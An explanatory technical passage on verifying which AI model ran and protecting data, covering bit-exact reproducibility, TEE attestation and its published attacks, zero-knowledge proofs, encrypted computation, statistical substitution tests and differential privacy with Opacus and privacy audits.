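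In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) leaves the server's software unchanged and records the conditions of each run. Repeated runs gave identical bits when they used the same GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work between GPUs. The exception was a routine for some quantized models that added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on a CPU, so a verifier may not need the same GPU.

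Comparing outputs exactly has the same advantage as comparing files exactly. If a verifier accepts small differences, a dishonest operator can hide messages in them or run altered software, and then blame the discrepancy on rounding. But *DiFR* (2025) notes that many companies use several types of GPU and their own software, and for them a tolerance may be the only practical option. A team that wants exact comparisons later should save the conditions on Cankaya's list with every test result, especially the batch size, which can change from moment to moment.

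## Proving which model ran and computing on hidden data

Checking a model's hashes requires having its files, which a user who sends requests to somebody else's server doesn't have. Suppose the hospital needs a much larger model for its letters and rents access to one from a cloud company. The company could save money by running a smaller model than the one it advertises, and its staff might read the letters, which contain patients' names.

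Protected hardware can provide this with a modest slowdown, but the customer has to trust the chip's maker. Zero-knowledge proofs can show which model produced an answer, and encrypted computation can hide the letters. Neither needs special chips, but both are far slower.

### Attestation by the chip

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's owner. On a server, it usually covers a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the hardware with others. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the cloud company's software never has. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a matching mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this mode extends the protection to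 the GPU and encrypts data moving between the chips.

The hospital still needs to know that the protection is on and which software is running. Attestation provides this evidence in four steps:

1. **Measurement.** As the virtual machine starts, trusted firmware computes a hash of the software it loads.
2. **Signed report.** The processor puts this hash in a report and signs it with a key that can be traced to the chip's maker. The hospital usually supplies a random number for the report, so that nobody can reuse an old one. The GPU signs a report of its own.
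3. **Verification.** The hospital checks both signatures, compares the hash with the one it expects, and rejects machines with outdated firmware.
4. **Key release.** Only then does the hospital, or a service acting for it, send the key that decrypts the letters or the model's weights.

The launch hash usually covers the software but not the weights, because the server loads them later. To prove which model ran, the measured software must check the weights against a hash or signature and refuse any that don't match. The hospital also has to know what the software does, which is easiest if the developers publish the source code and anyone can rebuild it and get the same hash. A valid report does not show that the software has no bugs.

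Remote attestation also doesn't show where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could divert a connection so that the user verifies a legitimate server but encrypts the data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The weakness affected real services, including Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

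### What the protection costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, ran language models on the same machine with the protection on and off. On NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, well-configured software produced about 1–3% less text per second with the protection on. Standard software produced 30–40% less in some configurations.

The slowdown comes mostly from communication, because the GPU calculates as fast as before. Each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer with the protection on. One model needed about 185 commands per step of text generation, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.51. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. When several GPUs share a model, encrypting the traffic between them slows it further. The largest model in the study, Qwen3.5 with 397 billion weights, ran on eight GPUs and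 lost 2% to 11% of its throughput, depending on the length of the input.

Other researchers measured different losses on the older H100. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports a loss of 4–8%, which shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models on a Google Cloud machine. Throughput fell by 15% for Mistral-7B and 17% for a Qwen model with 30 billion weights. (The paper reports 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower speed.) The first token also took 22% and 28% longer to arrive. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity and then testing with real traffic, which seems sensible because the loss depends heavily on the serving software.

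Attestation does not have to slow the model down. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a system that adds its own attestation to a protected virtual machine and GPU, and reports no further slowdown when the system served a Llama model with eight billion weights.

### Trust in the chip maker

A customer who relies on attestation trusts the chip's maker to keep its signing keys safe and to design hardware and firmware without serious flaws. Researchers have repeatedly shown that attackers with physical access to the machine can exploit such flaws.

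In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a cheap device attached to the server's memory. According to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes about three minutes and also requires control of the operating system. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines. They could then run AI workloads outside the protection of NVIDIA's GPUs. A dishonest operator with a stolen attestation key could run any model on an ordinary machine and still send the hospital a valid report.

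A newer attack, DDRop, also needs brief physical access and control of the server's software. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that the attack can interfere with protected virtual machines from both companies and forge attestation reports on Intel's. The parts for the device cost $159. The attack works because these processors don't check whether encrypted memory is up to date, so they accept old data as current (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

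Chip makers usually reply that their products do not protect against physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. According to The Hacker News (2025), Intel, AMD and Arm responded similarly to Battering RAM, an earlier attack on older memory. AMD does sometimes fix problems it considers out of scope. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for another attack that requires physical access.

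This leaves a large gap for anyone who wants protection from the cloud company itself, because its staff can reach the machines. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering during delivery and access compelled by a government. Attestation is much more useful against a remote intruder or an administrator who never enters the data centre. To guard against physical access, the hospital has to rely on procedures such as audits of who can open the server racks.

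Some attacks need no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that lets a malicious operator read protected memory on AMD processors or forge valid attestation reports. On Intel processors, a malicious host can use an attack called TDXRay to infer secrets from how a program uses shared parts of the processor, such as its cache. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that software inside the TEE can prevent this by following the company's guidance, so whoever writes the serving software is responsible for part of the protection.

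### How a zero-knowledge proof of inference works

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs, which here are the model's weights. The user doesn't have to trust the operator's hardware. The method has four steps:

1. **Commit.** The model's maker publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them.
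2. **Translate.** A compiler turns the network into equations between whole numbers, called arithmetic constraints. EZKL, an open-source tool, starts from a model in ONNX, a common exchange format that PyTorch can export. zkPyTorch starts from PyTorch itself.
3. **Prove.** The operator runs the model and produces a proof that the input, the answer and the committed weights satisfy every equation.
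4. **Verify.** The user checks the proof, which takes much less work than running the model.

With random checks, the last step takes little computation. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose the operator claims that A × B = C, where A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2), and C has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 8). The verifier picks a random column r, say (3, 5), and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. Both give (32, 70). If the operator had changed the 8 in C to a 9, the second result would be (32, 75) and the check would fail.

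For matrices with n rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about n³ steps and this check takes about n². At n = 4,096, the check takes over a thousand times fewer steps. A wrong C passes only if multiplying by r happens to cancel the error, and the chance of this is negligible when r is drawn from a huge range of numbers. Real systems use more elaborate versions of this idea and add cryptography so the verifier never sees the weights.

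In *NanoZK* (2026), the operator commits to the values that pass from each layer to the next and proves each layer separately, which lets many machines work at once. The user checks every layer's proof and compares the weight commitment with the one announced for the model. Without this comparison, the proofs show only that the operator ran some model correctly. The maker can sign the weight commitment to link it to the model's name.

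### Why rounding and non-linear layers are expensive

PyTorch models normally use floating-point numbers, which have a separate exponent and need rounding after almost every operation. Expressing each rounding as equations would take a lot of computation, so proof systems usually convert the model to fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with an agreed scale.

For example, with two decimal places, 1.37 becomes 137 and 2.45 becomes 245. Their product is 33,565, which stands for 3.3565. To get back to two decimal places, the operator has to divide by 100, drop the remainder, and prove that it did both correctly. It can use the equation 33,565 = 100 × 335 + 65. But 33,565 = 100 × 334 + 165 is also true, so the operator must prove that its remainder lies between 0 and 99. A standard way is to write the remainder in binary and add a constraint for each digit. So even if the multiplication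 needs only one constraint, the rounding after it needs several more.

Non-linear layers are even harder to prove. Softmax, the step in attention that turns scores into proportions, uses exponentials and division, which can't be written as a short equation in whole numbers. Many systems instead prove that each pair of input and output appears in a lookup table. Attention compares every token with every other, so 512 tokens produce 512 × 512 = 262,144 scores per attention head, or 8.4 million per layer in a model with 32 heads. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), softmax took 56–64% of the proving time for four models with between one and two billion weights. Matrix multiplications outside attention took only 4 to 6 of the total 41 to 59 seconds.

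The proof covers the fixed-point copy of the model, not the floating-point original. If rounding makes the copy less accurate, the operator can produce a valid proof for a worse answer than the original would have given. As with quantized copies, the maker's signature doesn't cover the converted weights.

Using fewer digits would make the copy less accurate and might not make it much faster to prove. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) compared 16-bit and 12-bit weights in DeepProve, a proof system for neural networks, and found that the length of the text affected proving time much more than the precision of the weights did. Increasing the text from 4 to 32 tokens made proving take about 1.8 times as long.

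### How fast current systems are

The times below come from different machines, so they show the general scale of the cost and not which system is best.

| System | Model | What the time covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small, 0.12 billion weights | 16 tokens | 104 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large, 0.77 billion weights | 16 tokens | 526 s |
| zkLLMPoT | 0.125 billion weights | 512 tokens | 16 s |
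| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion weights | 512 tokens | 131 s |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | The whole inference | 388 s |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 13 billion weights | One pass through the model | 803 s |
| ZKTorch | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | One token | 2,646 s |

zkLLMPoT is designed mainly for proofs about training, and its times cover the operations that its prototype supports. DeepProve ran on 32 CPU threads without a GPU.

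*DiFR* is the source for ZKTorch and the larger zkLLM model. It also cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM would take about 18 days, plus 23 days for commitments. That estimate looks much too high. The weights don't change between tokens, so a single commitment, which takes 986 seconds, can be reused for every answer. A single pass can also check many tokens at once, as zkLLMPoT's does. Still, a proof that takes minutes is too slow for the hospital's everyday post, though it might be worthwhile for an occasional decision that somebody later disputes.

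Checking a proof is much quicker. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on the smaller Llama-2 model. The proof was 183 kB and took 2.36 seconds to verify.

The same paper proposes a method that needs less computation. The operator commits to all the intermediate values of a run, using a Merkle tree, and then reveals only those along randomly chosen paths through the network. The user recalculates these values and checks that they are consistent. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.44 milliseconds, but the proof grew to about 3.4 MB. The check is statistical, so an operator who cheats in only a small part of the calculation may escape detection. It also reveals some of the weights, which may be unacceptable to a maker who wants to keep the model secret.

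None of these proofs hides the letters from the operator, who needs the input to run the model.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with data that it cannot read. The toy RSA key from earlier, with the product 33, public exponent 3 and secret exponent 7, shows the principle. To encrypt 2 and 4, the hospital raises each to the 3rd power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which gives 8 and 31. The server multiplies these without decrypting them and takes the remainder again, which gives 17. The hospital decrypts 17 with its secret exponent and gets 8, which is 2 × 4.

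This toy scheme can only multiply, but neural networks also need addition. It also isn't secure, because anyone can encrypt every possible number and compare the results. Modern schemes allow both operations and add random noise to hide each value. The noise grows with every operation, and too much makes the result unreadable, so the server has to reduce it from time to time with a slow procedure called bootstrapping.

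Concrete ML, an open-source library from the company Zama, applies this method to PyTorch models. A developer quantizes a model to small whole numbers and compiles it into a program that works on encrypted data. The user encrypts the input and keeps the secret key, the server runs the program, and the user decrypts the result. Non-linear functions are a problem here too, and Concrete ML handles them with encrypted lookup tables. Systems for larger models often use CKKS, a 2017 scheme that works with approximate numbers, and approximate these functions with additions and multiplications.

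In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) ran GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, entirely under encryption on one H100. The user sends a prompt and can stay offline until the answer is ready. Processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds and each token after that took 544 seconds, so a 100-token answer would take more than 16 hours. Their optimisations had already reduced the time per token from 4,715 seconds. Storing earlier results, for example, cut the bootstraps per token from 11,751 to 1,072.

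*Cachemir* (2026) also covers a larger model, Llama-3 with eight billion weights, but it timed the parts of the calculation separately and estimated the total. *AEGIS* (2026) notes that as the text gets longer, the encrypted data and prepared weights soon exceed the memory of one GPU. Both AEGIS and *TurboFHE* (2026) divide the work among several GPUs.

The server can go much faster if the client does the difficult, non-linear steps. *CipherGenome* (2026), a system for analysing DNA, takes this approach and processed 1,024 tokens in 6.85 seconds on two H100s, compared with 1.33 seconds without encryption. However, the client has to stay connected throughout, and the 1,024 tokens require about 9 GB of traffic (8.94 MB per token).

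### Splitting data between several servers

Secure multi-party computation protects data by dividing it between organisations that don't share their pieces with each other. Suppose the hospital wants to hide the number 42. It gives one server 77 and another 65. Each looks like a random number, but they add up to 142, and the last two digits are 42. To multiply the hidden number by 2, each server doubles its own share and keeps the last two digits, which gives 54 and 30, and these add up to 84. Neither server learns the original number or the result.

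The servers can add hidden numbers without communicating, but they must exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers or to carry out comparisons and other non-linear steps. A large model needs many of these exchanges, so network speed matters as much as processor speed.

CrypTen, a library from Facebook's AI researchers, offers secret-shared tensors that developers can use much like ordinary PyTorch tensors. It assumes that the companies running the servers follow the agreed steps, even if they try to learn about the data. If all the companies pool their shares, they can read everything, so the hospital would have to choose companies that are unlikely to collude.

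*FESC* (2026) cites PUMA, a system that splits the work among three servers and takes about five minutes to generate one token with a seven-billion-weight Llama model. This is still faster than Kanpak and Unat's result for a model less than a fiftieth of the size, because the servers can exchange messages instead of bootstrapping.

Neither homomorphic encryption nor multi-party computation shows by itself that the right model ran. A server can run a cheaper model on the hospital's encrypted letters, and the answer will still decrypt normally. To rule this out, the operator would have to add a proof of the calculation, which would make an already slow method slower.

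### Statistical tests of a model's identity

An outsider can also check the answers for signs of a substituted model, without the provider's cooperation. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats this check as a hypothesis test. The auditor assumes that the provider is honest and raises an alarm only if the answers would be very unlikely under that assumption. The test has two error rates: how often it flags an honest provider and how often it misses a dishonest one.

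In a simple example, the advertised model answers "yes" to 60% of certain questions and a cheaper substitute to 50%. The auditor asks 100 of these questions and raises an alarm if 51 or fewer answers are "yes". This test wrongly flags an honest provider about 4% of the time and catches a provider that always uses the substitute about 62% of the time.

A cautious provider would substitute only some answers. If it sends one request in ten to the cheaper model, the share of "yes" answers falls from 60% to 59%, and the chance of an alarm is about 6%, barely more than for an honest provider. To bring both error rates down to 5%, the auditor needs about 265 questions for complete substitution and about 26,000 for one in ten. The number of questions grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a tenth of the difference takes a hundred times as many.

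Better tests use more of the information in each answer. For each prompt, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares one answer from the provider with many from the auditor's own copy of the model. The auditor scores all the answers and records where the provider's answer ranks. If both use the same model, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. The prompts should look like ordinary requests, because a provider that recognised the audit could send those requests to the genuine model.

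An honest provider may run the right model with different settings, so a difference in output does not prove fraud. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of words), repetition penalties, default instructions and serving software among the settings that providers choose, usually without documenting them. A test that compares the provider with a single standard setup can mistake a difference in any of these for a substituted model. API-TAIL allows for different temperatures, then looks at the words the advertised model would have been least likely to choose.

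Accepting a wider range of settings reduces false accusations but makes it easier for a dishonest provider to substitute another model undetected. The published error rate of such a test therefore holds only for the settings and substitute models its designers considered. The result also describes the provider's behaviour over the whole sample, so it can't show which model sorted a particular letter.

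### The methods compared

| Method | What it shows | Whom or what one must trust | Hidden from the operator? | Largest model in the examples above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | A genuine protected machine started the expected software, which can check the weights | The chip makers, their firmware, and everyone with physical access | Yes, if the hardware resists attack | 397 billion weights (Asad and Grunseid) |
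| Zero-knowledge proof | The answer follows from the input and the committed weights, in fixed-point arithmetic | The proof system, its software, and the link between commitment and model name | No | 13 billion (zkLLM, zkLLMPoT) |
| Homomorphic encryption | Nothing about which model ran | The encryption scheme and the user's own key storage | Yes | 8 billion, with the total time estimated (Cachemir) |
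| Multi-party computation | Nothing about which model ran, unless the servers follow the agreed steps | The servers not to pool their shares | Yes | 7 billion (PUMA) |
| Statistical test | The answers as a whole are unlikely to come from the advertised model, at a stated error rate | The auditor's reference copy and assumptions about honest settings | No | Any model the auditor can run |

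## Limiting what a model reveals about its training data

Encryption can hide a hospital's letters while a server processes them, but a model trained on those letters may still reveal parts of them in its answers. Differential privacy limits this by bounding how much any one record can influence the trained model. PyTorch users can apply it with the Opacus library. The guarantee's strength depends on a few parameters the team chooses, and it holds only if the code does what the proof assumes.

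### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, an attacker who has a record tries to find out whether it was in a model's training data. Suppose a clinic trains a model only on letters about patients with HIV, and an attacker has a neighbour's appointment letter, which doesn't mention a diagnosis. If the attacker finds out that the letter was in the training data, they learn that the neighbour has HIV.

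A simple attack uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the correct answer. The loss is usually lower on training examples, so the attacker guesses that an example is a "member" of the training set when its loss falls below a threshold. An attacker who also flags half of all non-members learns little about any one person, so a more useful measure is how many members the attacker can detect at a very low false-positive rate, such as wrongly flagging only 0.1% of non-members.

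A limit on membership inference also limits worse attacks, such as extraction. Anyone who can extract a document from a model word for word also knows that the document was in the training data, so extraction can't be easy if membership is hard to detect.

### What epsilon and delta bound

Differential privacy compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

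P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ.

The factor e^ε is the limit described earlier, and delta (δ) is an extra allowance that must be tiny. The draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) gives the example of a method that picks one person out of n and publishes that person's record. This method satisfies the definition if δ is above 1/n, even though it destroys that person's privacy.

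Opacus' *FAQ* therefore suggests a δ below 1/n. Even that limit is fairly lax. With 50,000 records and δ = 0.00001, a method that published each record with probability 0.00001 would qualify, despite having a 39% chance of exposing at least one person. The usual training method adds bell-curve noise, which makes larger leaks steadily less likely, so it doesn't fail in this all-or-nothing way.

The bound still holds whatever people do with the finished model, as long as they don't use the training data again. If the hospital published the weights and a stranger quantized them, the quantized copy would meet the same bound, although the hospital's signature would no longer cover it.

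Differential privacy doesn't prevent inferences from general patterns. If the model learns that letters mentioning a certain drug go to oncology, people can guess why a patient takes that drug, even if none of that patient's letters were in the training data.

### How Opacus trains a model

In ordinary training, the software picks a batch of examples and calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the error on that batch. A very unusual letter can produce a large gradient and leave a visible mark on the weights. DP-SGD, the standard method for training neural networks with differential privacy, limits each example's effect and hides what remains under random noise. Yousefpour, Shilov and colleagues (2021), in *Opacus*, describe how the library does this:

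1. **Poisson sampling.** Opacus decides separately for each record whether to include it in the batch, always with the same probability, so batch sizes vary.
2. **Per-example gradients.** PyTorch normally provides only the average gradient for a batch. Opacus calculates one for each example.
3. **Clipping.** Opacus shrinks any gradient whose length exceeds a chosen limit. If the limit is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The gradient (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and stays as it is.
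4. **Noise.** Opacus adds the clipped gradients together, then adds a random number from a bell curve to each component. The noise multiplier, σ, is the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to the clipping limit.
5. **Accounting.** A part of the library called the accountant tracks the privacy loss of all the steps so far, and can report the current ε for a chosen δ.

The noise in step 4 doesn't depend on the batch size. In a batch of two examples it would swamp the gradients above, but in a batch of 500 it is small compared with the sum. This is why private training works best with large batches and a lot of data.

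A developer can switch to DP-SGD by adding as few as two lines of code, but training then takes more time and memory. In 2021, Yousefpour and colleagues tested small models and found that training took 2 to 2.9 times as long for three of them and 25 to 30 times as long for a fourth, a recurrent network. Storing a gradient for each example can take many times the usual memory in some layers. Version 1.6.0 of Opacus, released in May 2026, can divide a large model among several GPUs during training.

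Some models need changes first. Batch normalisation, a common step in image models, adjusts each example using the others in the batch, so no example has its own gradient. Opacus does not support training models that contain it.

### A worked example

Suppose a team trains a model on 50,000 records for 10,000 steps, with an expected batch size of 500 and a noise multiplier of 1. The sampling probability q is 500/50,000 = 0.01, so each record is used in about 100 steps.

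One way to add up the privacy loss is Gaussian differential privacy, which summarises the whole run in one number, μ. The attacker's task is then as hard as looking at a single measurement and deciding whether it came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1. For a large number of steps T, an approximate formula is

μ ≈ q × √(T × (e^(1/σ²) − 1)) = 0.01 × √(10,000 × 1.718) ≈ 1.31.

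Each μ corresponds to many pairs of ε and δ. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε × Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

With ε = 6, the first term is 0.000044 and the second is 0.000034, which leaves δ at about 0.00001. The team could therefore report an ε of about 6 at δ = 0.00001 for the run.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can detect up to Φ(−3.09 + 1.31), or about 4%, of members. This limit comes from the full privacy curve, which shows how many members an attacker can detect at each false-positive rate. The pair (6, 0.00001) is only one point on that curve, and the definition alone gives a much looser limit of e⁶ × 0.001 + 0.00001, or about 40%. Random guessing would detect 0.1%, so the run still leaks something. A team that publishes μ or the full curve as well as ε gives its users a much better idea of the risk.

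These figures are approximations, not certified bounds, and this formula tends to underestimate ε. Opacus' *Privacy Engine* documentation lists an optional accountant based on the formula, but the default accountant adds up the privacy loss numerically. A team that wants to claim a guarantee should report the default accountant's figure.

### NIST's guidelines for judging a claim

NIST's guidelines, SP 800-226, help organisations evaluate claims of differential privacy, including claims about machine learning, but do not set a pass mark (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). NIST published the final version in March 2025 and says the changes since the 2023 draft made the language more precise.

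Near and Darais arrange the things to check in a pyramid. ε and the unit of privacy, meaning what counts as one record, are at the top. Below them are the algorithm, whether the code implements it correctly, accuracy and bias. The lower layers cover who can query the data, whom the system has to trust, security and access control, and the base is the decision to collect the data at all. Each layer depends on those below it. If a thief copies the hospital's letters from an unlocked server, even a perfect ε makes no difference. Captain Compliance, a privacy software vendor, describes a similar pyramid in *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, its summary of the final version.

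According to the draft, the current consensus is that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many real systems use values between 1 and 20, where the protection is less certain. Captain Compliance reports that the final version warns about values above 10 and encourages organisations to publish the values they choose.

Teams choose larger values of ε because small ones reduce accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results from 2022 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The best private model with an ε of about 1 classified 60% of them correctly, and exceeding 80% required an ε of about 8. Models without differential privacy exceed 99%.

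The unit of privacy can matter more than ε. If the unit is one letter, the guarantee covers a patient with one letter but is much weaker for a patient with several. In the worked example, μ triples for a patient with three letters. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, an attacker could detect 80% of such patients, compared with 4% of patients with one letter. Near and Darais recommend protecting all of a person's data together by default. The hospital could do this by keeping at most three letters per patient and adding enough noise to cover all three. This is harder with text because a letter about one patient may also describe a relative, and it is unclear whose data that is.

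The draft highlights common mistakes as "privacy hazards". The table applies some of them to the letter sorter.

| Hazard | Example |
|---|---|
| Large ε | The bound is correct but too weak to rule out most attacks. |
| Comparing unlike guarantees | Two suppliers both advertise ε = 2, but one protects patients and the other single letters. |
| Other releases from the same data | An earlier model, trained on the same letters without noise, still leaks them. |
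| Home-made code | A programmer clips the average gradient instead of each example's. |
| Misplaced trust | The contractor who trains the model keeps a copy of the letters. |
| Unnecessary collection | The training set includes test results that the sorter never needed. |

Near and Darais hoped the guidelines would lead to a standard with recommended settings, and to certification for systems that meet it. This would help buyers, few of whom can check a privacy proof. But Gary Howarth of NIST, who co-wrote the final version, says there is "no simple answer" for balancing privacy with usefulness, and that teams have to decide case by case.

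### How software can break the proof

The most common mismatch between theory and code is in how batches are formed. Ordinary training software shuffles the records and works through them in order, which is faster than Poisson sampling. Many developers of private models also shuffled but calculated ε as if they had used Poisson sampling. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* that this can substantially understate the privacy loss.

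The worked example helps show why. Shuffling uses each record exactly once in every 100 steps, but with Poisson sampling a record has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of not being used in those steps at all, so an attacker can be less sure that it left any trace. *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) notes that the difference can be large when σ is small.

Audits of shuffled training have also found more leakage than developers claimed, though often only with small batches and a powerful attacker (*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, 2024). Opacus uses Poisson sampling unless the user switches it off. Its documentation says that batches sampled in other ways don't fit the privacy accounting but are potentially "a good approximation". Relying on that approximation is risky when σ is small. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) still describes practical implementations as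 using shuffling.

Weak random numbers are another problem. PyTorch's default generator is fast but unsuitable for cryptography, because someone who sees enough of its output can predict the rest. Opacus's secure mode uses a better generator, but the mode is off by default because it slows training. An answer on PyTorch's forum, *Cryptographically Secure RNG in Opacus*, explains that if an insecure generator picks the batches, training is still differentially private, but the team training the model can't claim the extra privacy that random sampling provides.

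That benefit is large. If an attacker knew which 100 steps used a certain record, μ would be √100/σ = 10 instead of 1.31, and ε would be about 92. To exploit this, the attacker would have to reconstruct the generator's output, which is much harder than querying the model, but the proof no longer supports an ε of 6.

Rounding can also make the noise leak information. Suppose the three-digit machine from the earlier example publishes a secret value plus noise. If the result is 0.0123, the secret could be 0, with noise of 0.0123. It can't be 1, because the noise would have to be −0.9877, which needs four digits. An attacker can therefore rule out 1, which in theory must remain possible. Opacus' secure mode prevents some attacks of this kind.

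Teams usually train a model more than once. The Opacus FAQ recommends experimenting with secure mode off, which is faster, then turning it on and training the final model from scratch. But if the experiments use the same private records, the choice of settings may also reveal something about those records, and the final run's accountant doesn't include the earlier runs. A cautious team could count every run, in which case twenty runs like the one in the example would have a combined μ of 1.31 × √20, or 5.86, and an ε of about 41. Tighter analyses give lower totals when the team releases only the best model, and the team can avoid the problem by choosing its settings on public data.

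The table compares these cases, using the same approximation for sampling as before.

| Case | μ | ε at δ = 0.00001 | Members an attacker could detect at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 1.31 | 6 | 4% |
| Noise multiplier of 2 instead of 1 | 0.53 | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| A patient with three letters | 3.93 | 24 | 80% |
| Twenty runs, all counted | 5.86 | 41 | Over 99% |
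| A record in 100 steps known to the attacker | 10 | 92 | Nearly 100% |

### Privacy audits

An audit tests a privacy claim by attacking the training method. The auditor creates an unusual record, called a canary, and trains some models with it and some without. The auditor then uses an attack to try to tell the two groups apart. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) explains how the attack's error rates give a lower bound on ε.

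Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, and the attack reports the canary in 400 of the first group and 10 of the second. With 95% confidence, the true rate is at least 37% for models with the canary and at most 1.8% for models without it. The first rate is about 20 times the second, so ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3. This disproves a claim that ε is 1, but it doesn't prove a claim that ε is 6, because a better attack might find more leakage.

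In 2022 Florian Tramèr and colleagues used this approach to show, with near certainty, that an open-source implementation of a new private training method didn't meet its stated guarantee. Code therefore needs testing even when the proof behind the method is correct.

Training thousands of models is too expensive for most teams, so recent audits insert many canaries into a single training run. In *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), such an audit of DP-SGD reached 63% to 84% of the theoretical ε. It gave tighter bounds with 100 canaries than competing methods did with nearly 2,500. It could also detect coding errors, such as noise scaled for a clipping limit half as large as the one in use. The test requires an auditor who can see inside the training process, so it suits a team checking its own code.

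Modi and colleagues report that earlier audits of DP-SGD found privacy losses within about 30% of the proved ε under a broad range of assumptions about the attacker, including some where the attacker sees only the final model. Opacus' FAQ suggests that the real privacy loss may be much smaller than the proved ε, but audits give little support for this in the worst cases.

Some of those results now look too strong. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) examined two recent audits that use only the final model. In both, the auditors tried many attack thresholds and reported the one with the highest ε, without correcting for the role of luck in the best of many tries. The best valid bound was 74% lower where the theoretical ε was 1, and 12% lower where it was 10. Audits that use only the final model are therefore less conclusive at small values of ε, which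 offer strong protection. An auditor can avoid the error by choosing the threshold on one set of models and calculating the bound on another.

A low audit result is hard to interpret. Modi and colleagues changed DP-SGD to filter out unusual records during training, and proved that the change doesn't increase the theoretical ε. Standard audits then gave an ε of almost zero, with little loss of accuracy. The researchers leave open whether the new method is far more private than their proof shows or the audits are bad at detecting what it leaks. A supplier should therefore not advertise a low audited value as a guarantee.

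The gap between the stated and audited ε also appears in language models, where it is often much wider. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) audited Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion weights, after training with a stated ε of 5. In one setting, the audit found an ε of only 0.086.

"Empirical epsilon" can also mean different things. One method in *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a software framework for audits, calculates a confidence interval at each threshold and reports the highest upper bound. This is reasonably cautious for a company assessing its own risk, but an auditor trying to disprove a claim needs the lower bound.

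### Language models trained with differential privacy

Google used DP-SGD throughout the main training of VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights. When Google released it in 2025, it was the largest open-weight model trained this way. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly one or two pages of text. Google's software packed short documents together into one sequence and split long ones across several. Some documents appeared up to seven times in the training data, and each repeat counts as a separate unit. The guarantee of ε = 2 therefore doesn't extend to a person whose name appears on a hundred web pages, or even to the author of one long article.

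Google used a version of Poisson sampling that keeps the batch size fixed by padding small batches and cutting large ones, and its privacy accounting allowed for these changes. The average batch contained about 518,000 sequences, and training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, which few organisations could afford.

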